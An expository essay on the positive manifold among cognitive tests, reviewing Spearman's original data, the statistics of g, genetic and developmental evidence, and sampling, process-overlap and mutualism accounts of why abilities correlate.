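# The positive manifold: do cognitive abilities rise together?

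## What the positive manifold is and why it matters for a single scale of intelligence

The positive manifold is the pattern in which all, or nearly all, pairs of cognitive tests correlate positively across the individuals tested. People who know many words also tend to be good at continuing a number series, repeating a list of digits backwards and turning shapes over in their heads, although these tasks have little in common on the surface. Psychologists have found the pattern repeatedly for more than a century, but they still disagree about what produces it. It bears on whether intelligence is one quantity, of which a person can have more or less, or a set of abilities with no common measure. The question now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), since Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, also found a positive manifold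 among 591 language models.

### Spearman's schoolboys

In his 1904 paper *General Intelligence*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman took some of his data from a preparatory school that trained boys mainly for Harrow. He used their examination ranks in Classics, French, mathematics and English, which included all lessons taught in English, such as history and geography. Older boys tended to rank higher, so he adjusted each boy's rank for age. He then calculated how closely the ranks in each pair of subjects agreed for the 22 boys who also took music lessons.

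| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |

A value of 0 would mean that a boy's place in one subject gave no clue to his place in the other, and a value of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical. The average here is 0.71. Spearman also had the boys listen to pairs of tones and write down which was higher, and he obtained a ranking of their musical ability. Both measures correlated positively with all four school subjects (0.45 to 0.66) and with each other (0.40). He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)".

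Results from twenty-two boys at one school are weak evidence for that. With so few people, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9, and pupils of the same teachers may differ in diligence as much as in ability. The pattern is accepted because later researchers found it with thousands of people and very different tests.

### Correlation, component, loading and factor

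To compute a correlation, first express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. Then multiply each person's two scores together and take the mean of the products:

r = (1/n) × Σ z<sub>A</sub> z<sub>B</sub>

Here n is the number of people, and z<sub>A</sub> and z<sub>B</sub> are one person's standardised scores on tests A and B. If r is 0.5, a person who scores one standard deviation above average on test A typically scores half a standard deviation above average on test B. At this correlation, if scores follow the usual bell curve, a third of the people who are above average on one test are below average on the other. Spearman noticed such cases, including the school's best musician, who was far from the top in his studies.

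The other terms all concern variance, which is the standard deviation squared and measures how widely scores spread. After standardisation every test has a variance of 1, so a set of k tests has a total variance of k. A researcher can replace each person's k scores with a single total that gives some tests more weight than others. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the total's variance without limit. The first principal component is the weighted total with the largest variance. Its variance divided by k is its share of the variance, which measures how much of the differences between people on all the tests the single total captures.

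A test's loading is its correlation with that total. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the total captures, and the average of the squares is the share it captures across all the tests. Spearman's four subjects have loadings of 0.94 for Classics, 0.90 for French, 0.87 for English and 0.84 for mathematics. The squares average 0.79, so one number per boy captures 79 per cent of the variance in the four subjects.

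The general factor, or g, is the single dimension that best summarises the correlations among a set of tests. Like any factor, it is an unobserved variable that a statistician postulates to explain those correlations, and it leaves out whatever is peculiar to a single test, including measurement error. Researchers often use the first principal component as an estimate of g, but a principal component is a sum of the actual scores, so it includes some of that peculiar variance and accounts for a different percentage of the total. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports both percentages for the same four tests, which members of a large British health study took. The correlations among the tests ranged in size from 0.30 to 0.41. The first principal component accounted for 55 per cent of the variance and the general factor for 40 per cent. The factor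 model met the study's standard of fit only after the researchers allowed two reasoning tests a residual correlation of 0.17, which is a correlation that remains between two tests once the general factor has been removed from both.

### The standard human figures

Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation among a wide range of cognitive tests in humans at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variance at 40 to 50 per cent. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, rely on the largest re-analysis, in which the psychologist John Carroll re-examined more than 400 studies from the twentieth century. A general component accounted for around 40 per cent of the variance, sometimes more, in every study, including those by researchers who claimed to have found no general factor.

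Most of that evidence came from Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) pooled 97 samples with 52,340 people. A general factor appeared in 94 of the samples. In 71 it was the only factor, and in the other 23 it was common to several factors. The first factor explained 45.9 per cent of the variance on average, but its size varied a good deal with the tests and the people. The standard deviation was 12.9 points, so a sample with a third or with nearly 60 per cent would not be unusual.

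The average correlation and the share of variance are one fact in two forms. Take k standardised tests, every pair of which correlates at the same positive r. No test stands out, so the best weights are equal, and since their squares must add up to 1, each is 1/√k. The variance of the weighted total is then 1/k times the sum of all the entries in the correlation table. That table has k ones on its diagonal and k(k − 1) entries of r elsewhere, so the variance of the total comes to 1 + (k − 1)r. Divided by the total variance, k, this gives

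share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With 20 tests at r = 0.45, the share is 9.55/20, or about 48 per cent. Other values of k and r give the following shares.

| Correlation between every two tests | 4 tests | 20 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 40% | 24% | 21% |
| 0.45 | 59% | 48% | 46% |
| 0.71 | 78% | 72% | 71% |

As the number of tests grows, the first component's share of the variance falls towards r. A factor leaves out what is peculiar to each test, so if every test has the same loading a, any two tests correlate at a², and the factor's share is also a², however many tests there are. An average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 should therefore go with a general factor that accounts for a little under half the variance. In real sets of tests, the correlations differ from pair to pair, and using their average as r in the formula gives a minimum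 for the first component's share.

The table also shows why a percentage is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Even four tests with nothing in common yield a first component with a quarter of the variance. In the example with 20 tests, the first component accounts for 48 per cent, and the remaining 52 per cent is spread evenly over 19 others, with less than 3 per cent each. The first component is therefore much larger than any other but still does not account for more than half of the differences between people.

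### How much the general factor adds to the correlations

*What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?* points out that a positive manifold guarantees that every test correlates positively with the first principal component. A researcher who finds the positive correlations and then extracts a general component has therefore not made a second discovery. In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Stephen Jay Gould went further and argued that g was a necessary product of the statistical method. Deary and colleagues reject that, and on the arithmetic above they are right. The method produces a first component from any data, but for 20 unrelated tests that component would account for 5 per cent of the variance, and for human tests it accounts for nearly ten times as much. The positive correlations are a fact about people, though Deary and colleagues describe their cause as still a mystery.

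Large general factors also appear in measures of personality. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites a review by Ree and colleagues in which the dominant factor accounted for 41 to 64 per cent of the variance in measures of cognitive ability and 40 to 50 per cent in measures of personality. Few people would conclude from this that personality is a single quantity that some people have more of than others, so the size of a general factor in cognitive tests cannot alone establish that it corresponds to a single ability.

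Deary and colleagues write that the tests correlated positively in every study that Carroll re-analysed. But *g versus c*, which compares the intelligence of individuals with that of groups, reports that a close look at an archive of hundreds of correlation tables often reveals low, zero and negative values. It calls these "rotten apples" that test designers should remove from later versions. That is reasonable if the odd results come from badly made questions. But dropping whatever fails to correlate with the rest also makes the manifold more uniform, which may explain some of the uniformity of published tests. The low and negative values are still a minority, and they do not threaten the overall pattern.

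### The dispute over a single scale

People who think of intelligence as one scale have evidence beyond the percentages. Deary and colleagues note that when a large group takes two different sets of diverse tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly, so a person's standing depends little on which tests the psychologist chose. That standing is also durable, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and at about 80, and it correlates with school results, performance at work and length of life. A number with these properties is a useful summary of a person. This makes it easy to treat intelligence as a quantity that evolution, schooling or engineering could raise as a whole.

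Opponents of a single scale hold that abilities trade off, because any mind has limited time, energy and material, and a design that suits one task will suit another less well. If so, minds cannot all be ranked from lowest to highest, and no mind can improve at everything at once. (The psychologists Louis Thurstone and Howard Gardner also rejected Spearman's view, but because they thought there were several separate intelligences, which need not trade off.) The usual reply is that abilities go together. People with large vocabularies are on the whole better at arithmetic, and we would expect them to be worse if the two traded off.

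Part of the disagreement is over what it means to rank minds on one scale. Suppose again that 20 tests all correlate at 0.45 and that scores follow the bell curve. If two people are picked at random, the one with the higher total beats the other on any given test about three times in four. But one person beats the other on all 20 tests in only about 7 per cent of pairs, compared with about one pair in half a million if the tests were unrelated. In the other 93 per cent, each person is better at something, so the weights given to the tests affect how far apart the two are overall and sometimes which of them ranks higher. The human data therefore support a single scale as a good summary of ability, but not the claim that the more intelligent person is better at everything.

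### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments from the positive manifold often move from a statement about differences between people to one about improvement, and from there to one about limits, without a pause between them. Three claims are in play:

- Individuals who are better at A tend to be better at B.
- Raising A in one individual raises B in that individual.
- A and B can both keep rising beyond any level yet seen.

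In humans, the claim that individuals who do better on one cognitive task tend to do better on others is among the best supported in psychology. Correlation tables are the right kind of evidence for it, and there are hundreds of them.

Correlations between abilities are poor evidence on whether raising one ability raises another. Among Spearman's boys, Classics and mathematics had a correlation of 0.70. If one of the boys studied Greek for an extra hour every day, his mathematics might improve because he learned to concentrate, stay the same, or get worse because he had less time for algebra. All three outcomes are compatible with 0.70, because the correlation compares different boys and doesn't track changes in any one of them. To find out, researchers have to train people in one ability, leave a comparable group untrained, and test both groups on the other ability. Observational data can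 help, but only with a good deal of further argument about what caused what. Conversely, a drug that slightly improved every ability could work just as well in a population whose abilities were uncorrelated.

Correlations can't show whether A and B can both keep rising, because they contain no information about levels. The calculation begins by subtracting the group's average from every score, so if everybody gained ten points on every test, the correlations would stay the same. Something close to this has happened. James Flynn found that intelligence test scores rose from generation to generation through the middle half of the twentieth century, for reasons that remain unclear, and he was explicit that the rise did not affect how reliably or validly the tests compared people of the same generation. This is some evidence that average scores can rise a long way while the tests go on working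 as before. But the gains came from people within the ordinary human range, which leaves open whether abilities that rise together there would keep doing so far above it. Answering that would take either systems that have already passed the human range or a well-supported account of why the abilities correlate. Spearman's single function is one proposed account, but it has rivals, including the sampling model described in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, in which any two tests correlate because they share some underlying basic processes.

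## The view that one common ability lies behind the correlations

The common-cause account holds that one underlying property of a person raises performance on all cognitive tests. Spearman first proposed it to explain his schoolboys' ranks. Later defenders include the American psychologist Arthur Jensen and the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin. Many defenders rely on the research of the psychologist Ian Deary, but he and his colleagues leave the cause open.

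### Spearman's model

In *General Intelligence Factor* (1984), an encyclopaedia entry, Jensen sets out the model in its original form. Every mental test measures two things, a general factor g common to all tests and a specific factor s peculiar to that test. A person's standardised score on test i is then

x<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> g + s<sub>i</sub>

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the test's loading on g. The model assumes that the specific parts have nothing to do with g or with one another. If we multiply the equations for two tests together and take the mean over all the people, only one term survives:

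r<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> a<sub>j</sub>

Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.48.

The one-ability model also predicts how the correlations relate to one another. If any four tests are split into two pairs, the product of the two correlations should equal the product of all four loadings, whichever way the tests are paired. In Spearman's data on school subjects, pairing classics with French and English with mathematics gives 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53. Pairing classics with English and French with mathematics gives 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.52, and the remaining split gives 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47. These products are close for a sample of 22 boys. A larger set of tests checks the model much more strictly, since with 20 tests it has only 20 loadings to account for 190 correlations.

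Larger sets of tests usually don't fit a single factor, because tests of the same kind, such as two memory tests, correlate more strongly than their loadings on g predict. Psychologists who work with g now put a layer of broader abilities, such as memory, verbal ability and processing speed, between g and the individual tests. Deary and colleagues explain that, on this hierarchical model, people do well at recalling a story because they are generally intelligent, good at memory tests and good at this particular test, and partly because they are having a good day. A test's loading on g is then its loading on the broader ability multiplied by that ability's loading on g.

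This description could be accurate whatever produced the scores. The causal claim adds a prediction about what would happen if g changed. If something raised a person's g by one standard deviation, their score would rise by 0.8 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.3 on a test with a loading of 0.3, and no score would fall. Spearman believed that g was real. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he thought of it as a "mental energy" from an unknown physical source, which some people had little of and others had in abundance.

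### Different tests, nearly the same g

If g is a property of people, the choice of tests should make little difference to it. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues tested this in *Just one g* (2004) with 436 adults from a study of twins raised apart, which also included spouses and other relatives. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries, which are sets of tests meant to cover a wide range of abilities. One battery concentrates on inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, and another on non-verbal reasoning and patterns. The third, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, mostly uses free answers instead of multiple choice. The researchers fitted a hierarchical model to each battery and estimated the correlations among the three general factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. These estimates exclude measurement error and whatever is peculiar to single tests, so people's actual total scores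 would agree less closely. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a replication with five batteries.

Some agreement of this kind is automatic. Johnson and colleagues mention a 1938 theorem by the statistician Wilks, which shows that any two weighted sums of the same positively correlated variables will correlate at close to 1 if there are many variables and all the weights are positive. This is why different methods of extracting g from one set of tests give almost identical results. But the three batteries contain different tests, so their factors could have disagreed. If tests within a battery correlated at 0.45 and tests from different batteries at only 0.30, two general factors would correlate at 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. The result of nearly 1 means that tests from different batteries correlate as strongly as we would expect from the correlations within each battery.

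We can infer little about the cause from this agreement, because any process that made all cognitive tests correlate to a similar degree would produce it. Johnson and colleagues estimated that the general factor, g, accounted for only perhaps half the variance, with loadings from 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots to 0.85 for working out relationships in a family tree. They warn against treating the other half as noise, since some of the narrower abilities also appeared consistently across batteries.

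### Generalist genes

Plomin bases his argument on twin studies. Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If one twin's reading score predicts the other twin's mathematics score better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the genes that affect reading probably affect mathematics too. Researchers use such comparisons to estimate a genetic correlation, which is 0 when the genetic influences on two abilities are unrelated and 1 when they are the same.

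Kovas and Plomin (2007), in *Learning Abilities and Disabilities*, reviewed estimates of these genetic correlations. They ranged from 0.67 to 1.0 for reading and language, from 0.47 to 0.98 for reading and mathematics, and from 0.59 to 0.98 for language and mathematics, with an average of about 0.70. Correlations among more diverse abilities, such as verbal, spatial and memory skills, were above 0.50 and often near 1.0. Kovas and Plomin concluded that most of the genes involved are "generalist genes", which influence many abilities, although correlations below 1 mean that some genes are more specialised. Family and school circumstances that siblings share also had general effects, with a correlation of 0.74 between reading and mathematics at age 7. Influences particular to one child were more specific, with a correlation of 0.39. The common influences on children's abilities are therefore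 at least partly environmental.

Kovas and Plomin also predicted that most of the stretches of DNA found to be linked to one ability would also be linked to others. de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, examined this with data from seven short tests in UK Biobank, the large British health study. Between 11,263 and 331,679 people had taken each test. All the genetic correlations were positive, from 0.14 to 0.87, with an average of 0.53. A genetic general factor accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variance, but the share was 95 per cent for a test of switching between numbers and letters and 9 per cent for reaction time. In a separate Scottish sample, with four other tests, the average genetic correlation was 0.52.

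The researchers then examined the model more closely. A stretch of DNA that acts through g should affect each test in proportion to the test's genetic loading on g. They found 30 stretches associated with g, and only three of these departed significantly from the expected proportions. Another 21 stretches affected the tests unevenly but had no significant association with g. Evidently some genes act through g and others do not.

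*Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (Wootton, Shadrin and colleagues, 2024) analysed a larger set of twelve tests from the same British study. All 66 genetic correlations were again positive, but a single genetic factor fitted them poorly. Three factors fitted well, one for visual and spatial reasoning, one for verbal and analytic reasoning and one for reaction time. They correlated with one another at 0.65, 0.37 and 0.29. Adding a general factor above these three would not be evidence for g, because its three loadings can reproduce the three correlations exactly. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026) separated the genetics of reaction time, reasoning and acquired knowledge, and found that the genetic correlations with conditions such as schizophrenia and autism differed in size and direction from one domain to another. If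 all the relevant genes worked through g, each condition would be associated with all three domains in the same direction.

### Skills that grow together

Most of this evidence compares people's abilities at one point in time. Rhemtulla and Tucker-Drob (2011), in *Correlated longitudinal changes across linguistic, achievement, and psychomotor domains in early childhood*, studied change instead. They analyzed data on 8,950 children from a national American study that tested children up to three times between the ages of about four and seven. They estimated each child's starting level and rate of growth in each skill, then checked whether children who improved quickly in one skill also improved quickly in the others. The correlations among the rates of growth were as follows.

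| | Mathematics | Reading | Oral language | Gross motor | Fine motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Reading | 0.62 | – | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Oral language | 0.32 | 0.18 | – | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Gross motor | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.19 | – | 0.35 |
| Fine motor | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.35 | – |

All the correlations are positive, and only the lowest, between oral language and fine motor skill, could easily be due to chance. A common factor accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in growth. The researchers then controlled for six background variables, including the family's social position, the number of books at home and the child's health. The common factor's share fell from 58 to 31 per cent for starting levels, but only from 44 to 42 per cent for growth. These variables therefore explained little of why some children grew faster across abilities.

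This is stronger evidence than correlations at a single age, but it still compares different children, so it does not show that teaching a child to read will speed up her arithmetic. The common factor is also broader than intelligence. Growth in gross motor skill, tested by hopping, skipping, walking backwards and catching a bean bag, was more closely correlated with the common factor than growth in reading was. A general pace of maturation, or generally better teaching and care, would explain these results as well as a common mental ability would. Only 1,850 children took the third round of tests, because those who had already started kindergarten were not invited.

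Abilities also tend to decline together as people age. Deary and colleagues report that decline in a general factor accounts for half or more of the differences between people in how much their reasoning, memory and speed decline.

### Species that are good at several things

Comparisons between species bear more directly on the question of design, because the brains of a crow and an ostrich differ far more than the brains of two people. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, reviewed studies that count published reports of animals inventing a new behaviour, using tools or learning from one another. After correction for how much each group has been studied, chimpanzees, orang-utans and capuchin monkeys lead the primates in tool use and innovation. Crows and their relatives lead the birds in innovation. Across primates, innovation, tool use and social learning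 correlate positively. One analysis added deception and the extraction of hidden food, and all five measures loaded on the first principal component, while diet and group size loaded on the second.

Lefebvre takes the correlations to suggest that there are "few trade-offs", so a species that ranks high on one cognitive measure can also rank high on others. The counts rest on anecdotes, and observers may report more clever behaviour from animals they already think clever, but the counts also agree with laboratory results, such as how quickly animals adjust when the rewarded choice changes. The small number of independent cases is a more serious limit. High rates of innovation seem to have evolved only three or four separate times among primates, and three genera account for 96 per cent of the recorded tool use. The measures also favour flexible problem-solving. Lefebvre accepts that some abilities,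 such as birdsong and spatial memory, look more specialised, and his conclusion would be more general if it covered them.

### The argument against trade-offs

Defenders of a common cause can turn all this against the idea that abilities compete. Suppose that every mind had the same fixed stock of some resource to divide among its abilities. Whoever spent more on one would have less for the rest, so at least some pairs of abilities should correlate negatively. The earlier formula for the first component tells us how negatively. The variance of an equally weighted total is 1 + (k − 1)r, where r is now the average correlation, and if everyone had the same total this would have to be zero. So

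r = −1 / (k − 1)

For the five skills in the children's study, the average correlation among the gains would be −0.25, but it is actually 0.37. For the seven UK Biobank tests, it would be −0.17, but the average correlation among people's scores is 0.23. Negative correlations between cognitive tests occur, but they are rare, and there are none among the children's growth rates or the genetic correlations in UK Biobank.

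This is a good argument against the idea that everybody has a fixed stock of the same size. It would not work if people differed in how much they had to divide.

### A good fit does not identify the cause

The best-known objection to the common-cause account accepts the correlations but holds that something other than g might produce them. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, trace the point to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1914 that the data did not require a general factor by constructing a model without one. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, adds that the two models are statistically indistinguishable although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works, so collecting more test scores would not help decide between them. Tredoux (2025), taking Spearman's side in *A gaggle of g's*,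 argues that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point and that Thomson himself did not offer it as a description of the mind. Even if Tredoux is right, the correlations would be no better evidence for a single cause.

Humphreys (1994), in a dispute with Jensen, also held that behavioural evidence cannot decide between one determinant and many, and he recommended looking at what else the general factor correlates with. This suggests the best reply for defenders of g, which is that a common cause explains why different batteries agree, why the same genes affect different abilities, and why children's skills grow at related rates. Each finding may have another explanation, but a single cause would be the simplest explanation of all three.

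The reply is reasonable, but the findings are less independent than they look. Most of them are further examples of abilities varying together, now in genes or rates of growth, and the same question about the cause applies to each. Rhemtulla and Tucker-Drob describe Kovas and Plomin's account of three ways one gene could affect many abilities. It might influence a single brain region that serves them all, which is close to what Spearman had in mind. It might influence several regions that each serve a different ability, in which case the abilities would share genes but no mental capacity. Or it might influence several regions that each serve several abilities. Genetic correlations are compatible with all three. De la Fuente and colleagues say their own findings are not enough to determine what causes the positive manifold.

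The evidence establishes that many abilities share influences, including genes. To show that these influences act through one ability, researchers would need to find a brain property they can measure separately from test scores, then show that changing it changes every score in proportion to that score's loading on the general factor. Brain size, the most obvious candidate, has a genetic correlation of only 0.20 with the general factor in de la Fuente and colleagues' data. Deary and colleagues reviewed about ten years of research on genes and brain images and concluded that accounts of the mechanism were still lacking.

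## The view that the correlations arise without a common ability

Some psychologists accept the positive manifold but deny that one ability produces it. Godfrey Thomson argued that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small mental elements. Process overlap theory attributes the correlations to a few processes for controlling attention, which limit performance on most tests. On the mutualism view, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to grow. In all of these accounts, the general factor is a statistical result of how people differ.

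### Sampling: tests that share elements

In 1916 Thomson constructed ten imaginary tests, each containing between 20 and 1,500 elementary factors, with no general factor among them. Their correlations still formed the orderly hierarchy that Spearman took as the sign of g. In the mature version of Thomson's theory, the mind contains a large number of independent elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a random share of the bonds, and a person's score is the sum of the bonds it uses. Thomson never said definitively what the bonds were. Tredoux quotes a late list of his that includes inherited genes, acquired information, practised skills and "little habits of thought".

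*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) recommends the simplification that each element enters a test with a fixed probability, which lets us work out the correlation in a few lines. Suppose there are N elements, each with a variance of 1 across people. Test 1 uses a share p<sub>1</sub> of them and test 2 a share p<sub>2</sub>.

- The variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of test 1 is p<sub>1</sub>N and that of test 2 is p<sub>2</sub>N.
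- By chance the tests have about p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>N elements in common. Only these make the two scores vary together, so the covariance is p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>N.
- The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

r = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>N / √(p<sub>1</sub>N × p<sub>2</sub>N) = √(p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>)

With 1,000 elements and shares of 64 and 36 per cent, the tests use 640 and 360 elements and have about 230 in common, so their correlation is 230/480, or 0.48. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on g also correlate at 0.48 in Spearman's model. The results match because 0.8 and 0.6 are the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36. If we write a for √p, the sampling formula becomes r = a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>, which is Spearman's equation.

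Tredoux's charge that Thomson merely restated Spearman has some merit, because √p is also the correlation between a test and the total of all N elements. That total plays the same statistical role as g. But nothing in the model corresponds to a single property that could rise or fall on its own. If each test uses half the elements, the chance that a given element contributes to all 20 tests in a set is about one in a million. Two people could both have high totals because of quite different collections of elements.

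Sampling has more trouble with the size of the overlap it needs. When all tests use the same share p of the mind's elements, they correlate at p, so an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 means a typical test draws on nearly half of all the elements. Brain damage that destroyed every element behind a person's vocabulary should then destroy nearly half of those behind their spatial reasoning. Yet some patients lose verbal abilities and keep spatial ones, and others show the reverse. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports this objection and two others from Jensen and Hans Eysenck. The second is that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test ought to use few elements. The third is that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate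 highly.

A defender could reply that elements need not follow the surface content of a test, and that they may cluster. Bartholomew and colleagues extended the model so that it can produce several factors, according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. But the more freely the elements may cluster, the less the model rules out, and Jensen thought it too vague to refute. The model's one distinctive implication is that the positive manifold is a by-product of measurement, and would disappear if each test measured a single element. Nobody has built such tests, so we can't check this.

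### Process overlap: a shared bottleneck

In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) keep the idea that tests share processes but drop the assumption that the sharing is random. On their view, most tests use the executive processes that keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress misleading responses, and each test also uses processes particular to its own domain, such as verbal or spatial ones. One of their examples asks for the next number after 2, 4 and 8. Most people think of 16, but it isn't among the answers, so they have to suppress it and look for another rule. The answer is 14, because the differences go up by two. Part of the difficulty of this numerical item is resisting the obvious answer, and a puzzle with shapes can be difficult for the same reason.

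Their mathematics describes a person's chance of answering one test item correctly. For each domain l that the item involves, add up how far the person's processes exceed the difficulty:

S<sub>l</sub> = Σ<sub>m</sub> a<sub>l</sub> (θ<sub>lm</sub> − b<sub>l</sub>)

Here θ<sub>lm</sub> is the person's level on process m in domain l, b<sub>l</sub> is the difficulty of the item in that domain, and a<sub>l</sub> is how sharply the item separates strong from weak people. The chance of success is then a product over the domains:

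P(correct) = ∏<sub>l</sub> 1 / (1 + e<sup>−S<sub>l</sub></sup>)

Processes within a domain add up, so a strong one can make up for a weak one, but the chances of success in different domains multiply, so strength in one domain cannot fully make up for weakness in another. If a person is strong on the verbal part of an item (S = 3, a 95 per cent chance) and weak on the executive part (S = −1, a 27 per cent chance), the chance of a correct answer is 0.95 × 0.27, or 26 per cent. Doubling the verbal score to 6 raises this only to 27 per cent, the limit for any verbal score. If the model simply added the two scores, the person's original chance would be 88 per cent.

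Suppose a long verbal test and a long spatial test both make executive demands. Half the people have a 0.9 chance of meeting the executive demand of an item, and half have a 0.5 chance. The same is true of the verbal and spatial demands, and the three abilities are unrelated. A person's score on each test is then their executive chance multiplied by their chance of meeting the verbal or spatial demand, and scores on the two tests correlate at 0.48. If everyone had the same executive chance, the correlation would be zero. If the executive chances were 0.5 and 0.1 instead, it would be 0.79, because more of the errors would come from the shared executive demand. Kovacs and Conway use this effect to explain why abilities might correlate less strongly among more able people.

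The natural objection to the theory is that the executive chance in this simplified example is effectively a common cause. Kovacs and Conway answer that there are several executive processes, that different tests use different combinations of them, and that no process has to enter every test. They treat the general factor as a result of the correlations, much as socioeconomic status summarises income, education and occupation without producing them. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* likewise contrasts g as a cause of test performance with g as a consequence of it. Kovacs and Conway do regard narrower abilities, such as verbal ability, as real causes of test scores.

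The more separate the executive processes turn out to be, the further this theory departs from Spearman's. If people who were good at suppressing a response were nearly always good at holding a goal in mind too, a general executive ability would be the obvious explanation. Kovacs and Conway accept that other influences, including mutualism and the condition of the brain's connecting fibres, may also contribute to the general factor.

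The best evidence for this view comes from memory research. Verbal and spatial memory tasks correlate much more strongly when people must remember items while doing something else than when they only have to remember them. The theory predicts this because the added demand is executive. Its proponents also point out that scores on reasoning tests have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. If a single general ability had risen, both should have risen with it. Defenders of g can reply that the gains were in narrower abilities. That fits the figures, but it means that g did not cause the largest known change in test scores.

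### Mutualism: abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues took their model from ecology. A biologist who measured many lakes might find that those with clearer water also tended to have more plants and more kinds of fish. The biologist would not need a general factor of lake quality to explain this, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that the same is true of the mind. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make more efficient use of short-term memory.

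Each ability x<sub>i</sub> grows according to

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>(1 − x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>) + a<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>

The left side is the rate of growth. The first term on the right describes an ability developing alone. The ability grows at a speed set by a<sub>i</sub>, slows down, and stops at its independent limit K<sub>i</sub>, which represents constraints such as the size of the neural system involved. The second term adds the help from every other ability, where M<sub>ij</sub> is how much ability j helps ability i. The speeds and limits differ from person to person, but the M values are the same for everyone.

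Growth stops when the right side is zero. Dividing through by a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub> leaves

x<sub>i</sub> = K<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

so an ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. For all abilities together, this gives

x = (I − M)<sup>−1</sup>K

where x and K are lists of the final levels and the limits, M is the table of help, and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse adds up all the routes by which help can travel, including help that passes through a third ability on the way.

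With two abilities that help each other equally, at strength m, the solution is

x<sub>1</sub> = (K<sub>1</sub> + mK<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − m²) and x<sub>2</sub> = (K<sub>2</sub> + mK<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − m²)

Suppose that the two limits are independent across people and have the same variance. The covariance of x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> is then proportional to 2m, and the variance of each is proportional to 1 + m², with the same constant in both cases. The correlation is therefore

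r = 2m / (1 + m²)

and for m = 0.3 it is 0.6/1.09, or 0.55. A person with limits of 12 and 8 ends up at 15.8 and 12.7. The total has grown from 20 to 28.6, while the gap has narrowed from 4 to 3.1. Mutual help does this to everybody. It spreads people out in their totals and evens out the differences within each person, and the result is a positive correlation between abilities that began with none. Even one-way help is enough for a weaker one. If only the first ability helps the second, at the same strength, they correlate at 0.29.

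With more abilities, much weaker help is enough to produce the correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent limits and every M set to 0.05. The correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. When they made the help stronger within four groups of abilities (0.08) than between them (0.02), the simulation produced four narrower factors with a general factor above them, much like real test data. The people with high general scores shared no single trait that explained them. One might owe a high score to an exceptionally high limit on memory, another to one on language, and a third to having no low limits.

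The model also allows abilities to compete. Van der Maas and colleagues mention that becoming an expert at chess may leave no time for other specialisms. They varied the M values at random around 0.05 until about a fifth were negative, so that some abilities held others back. The correlations became more uneven, but their average hardly changed and a positive manifold remained. A population can therefore show a positive manifold even when many pairs of abilities trade off, as long as abilities mostly help one another.

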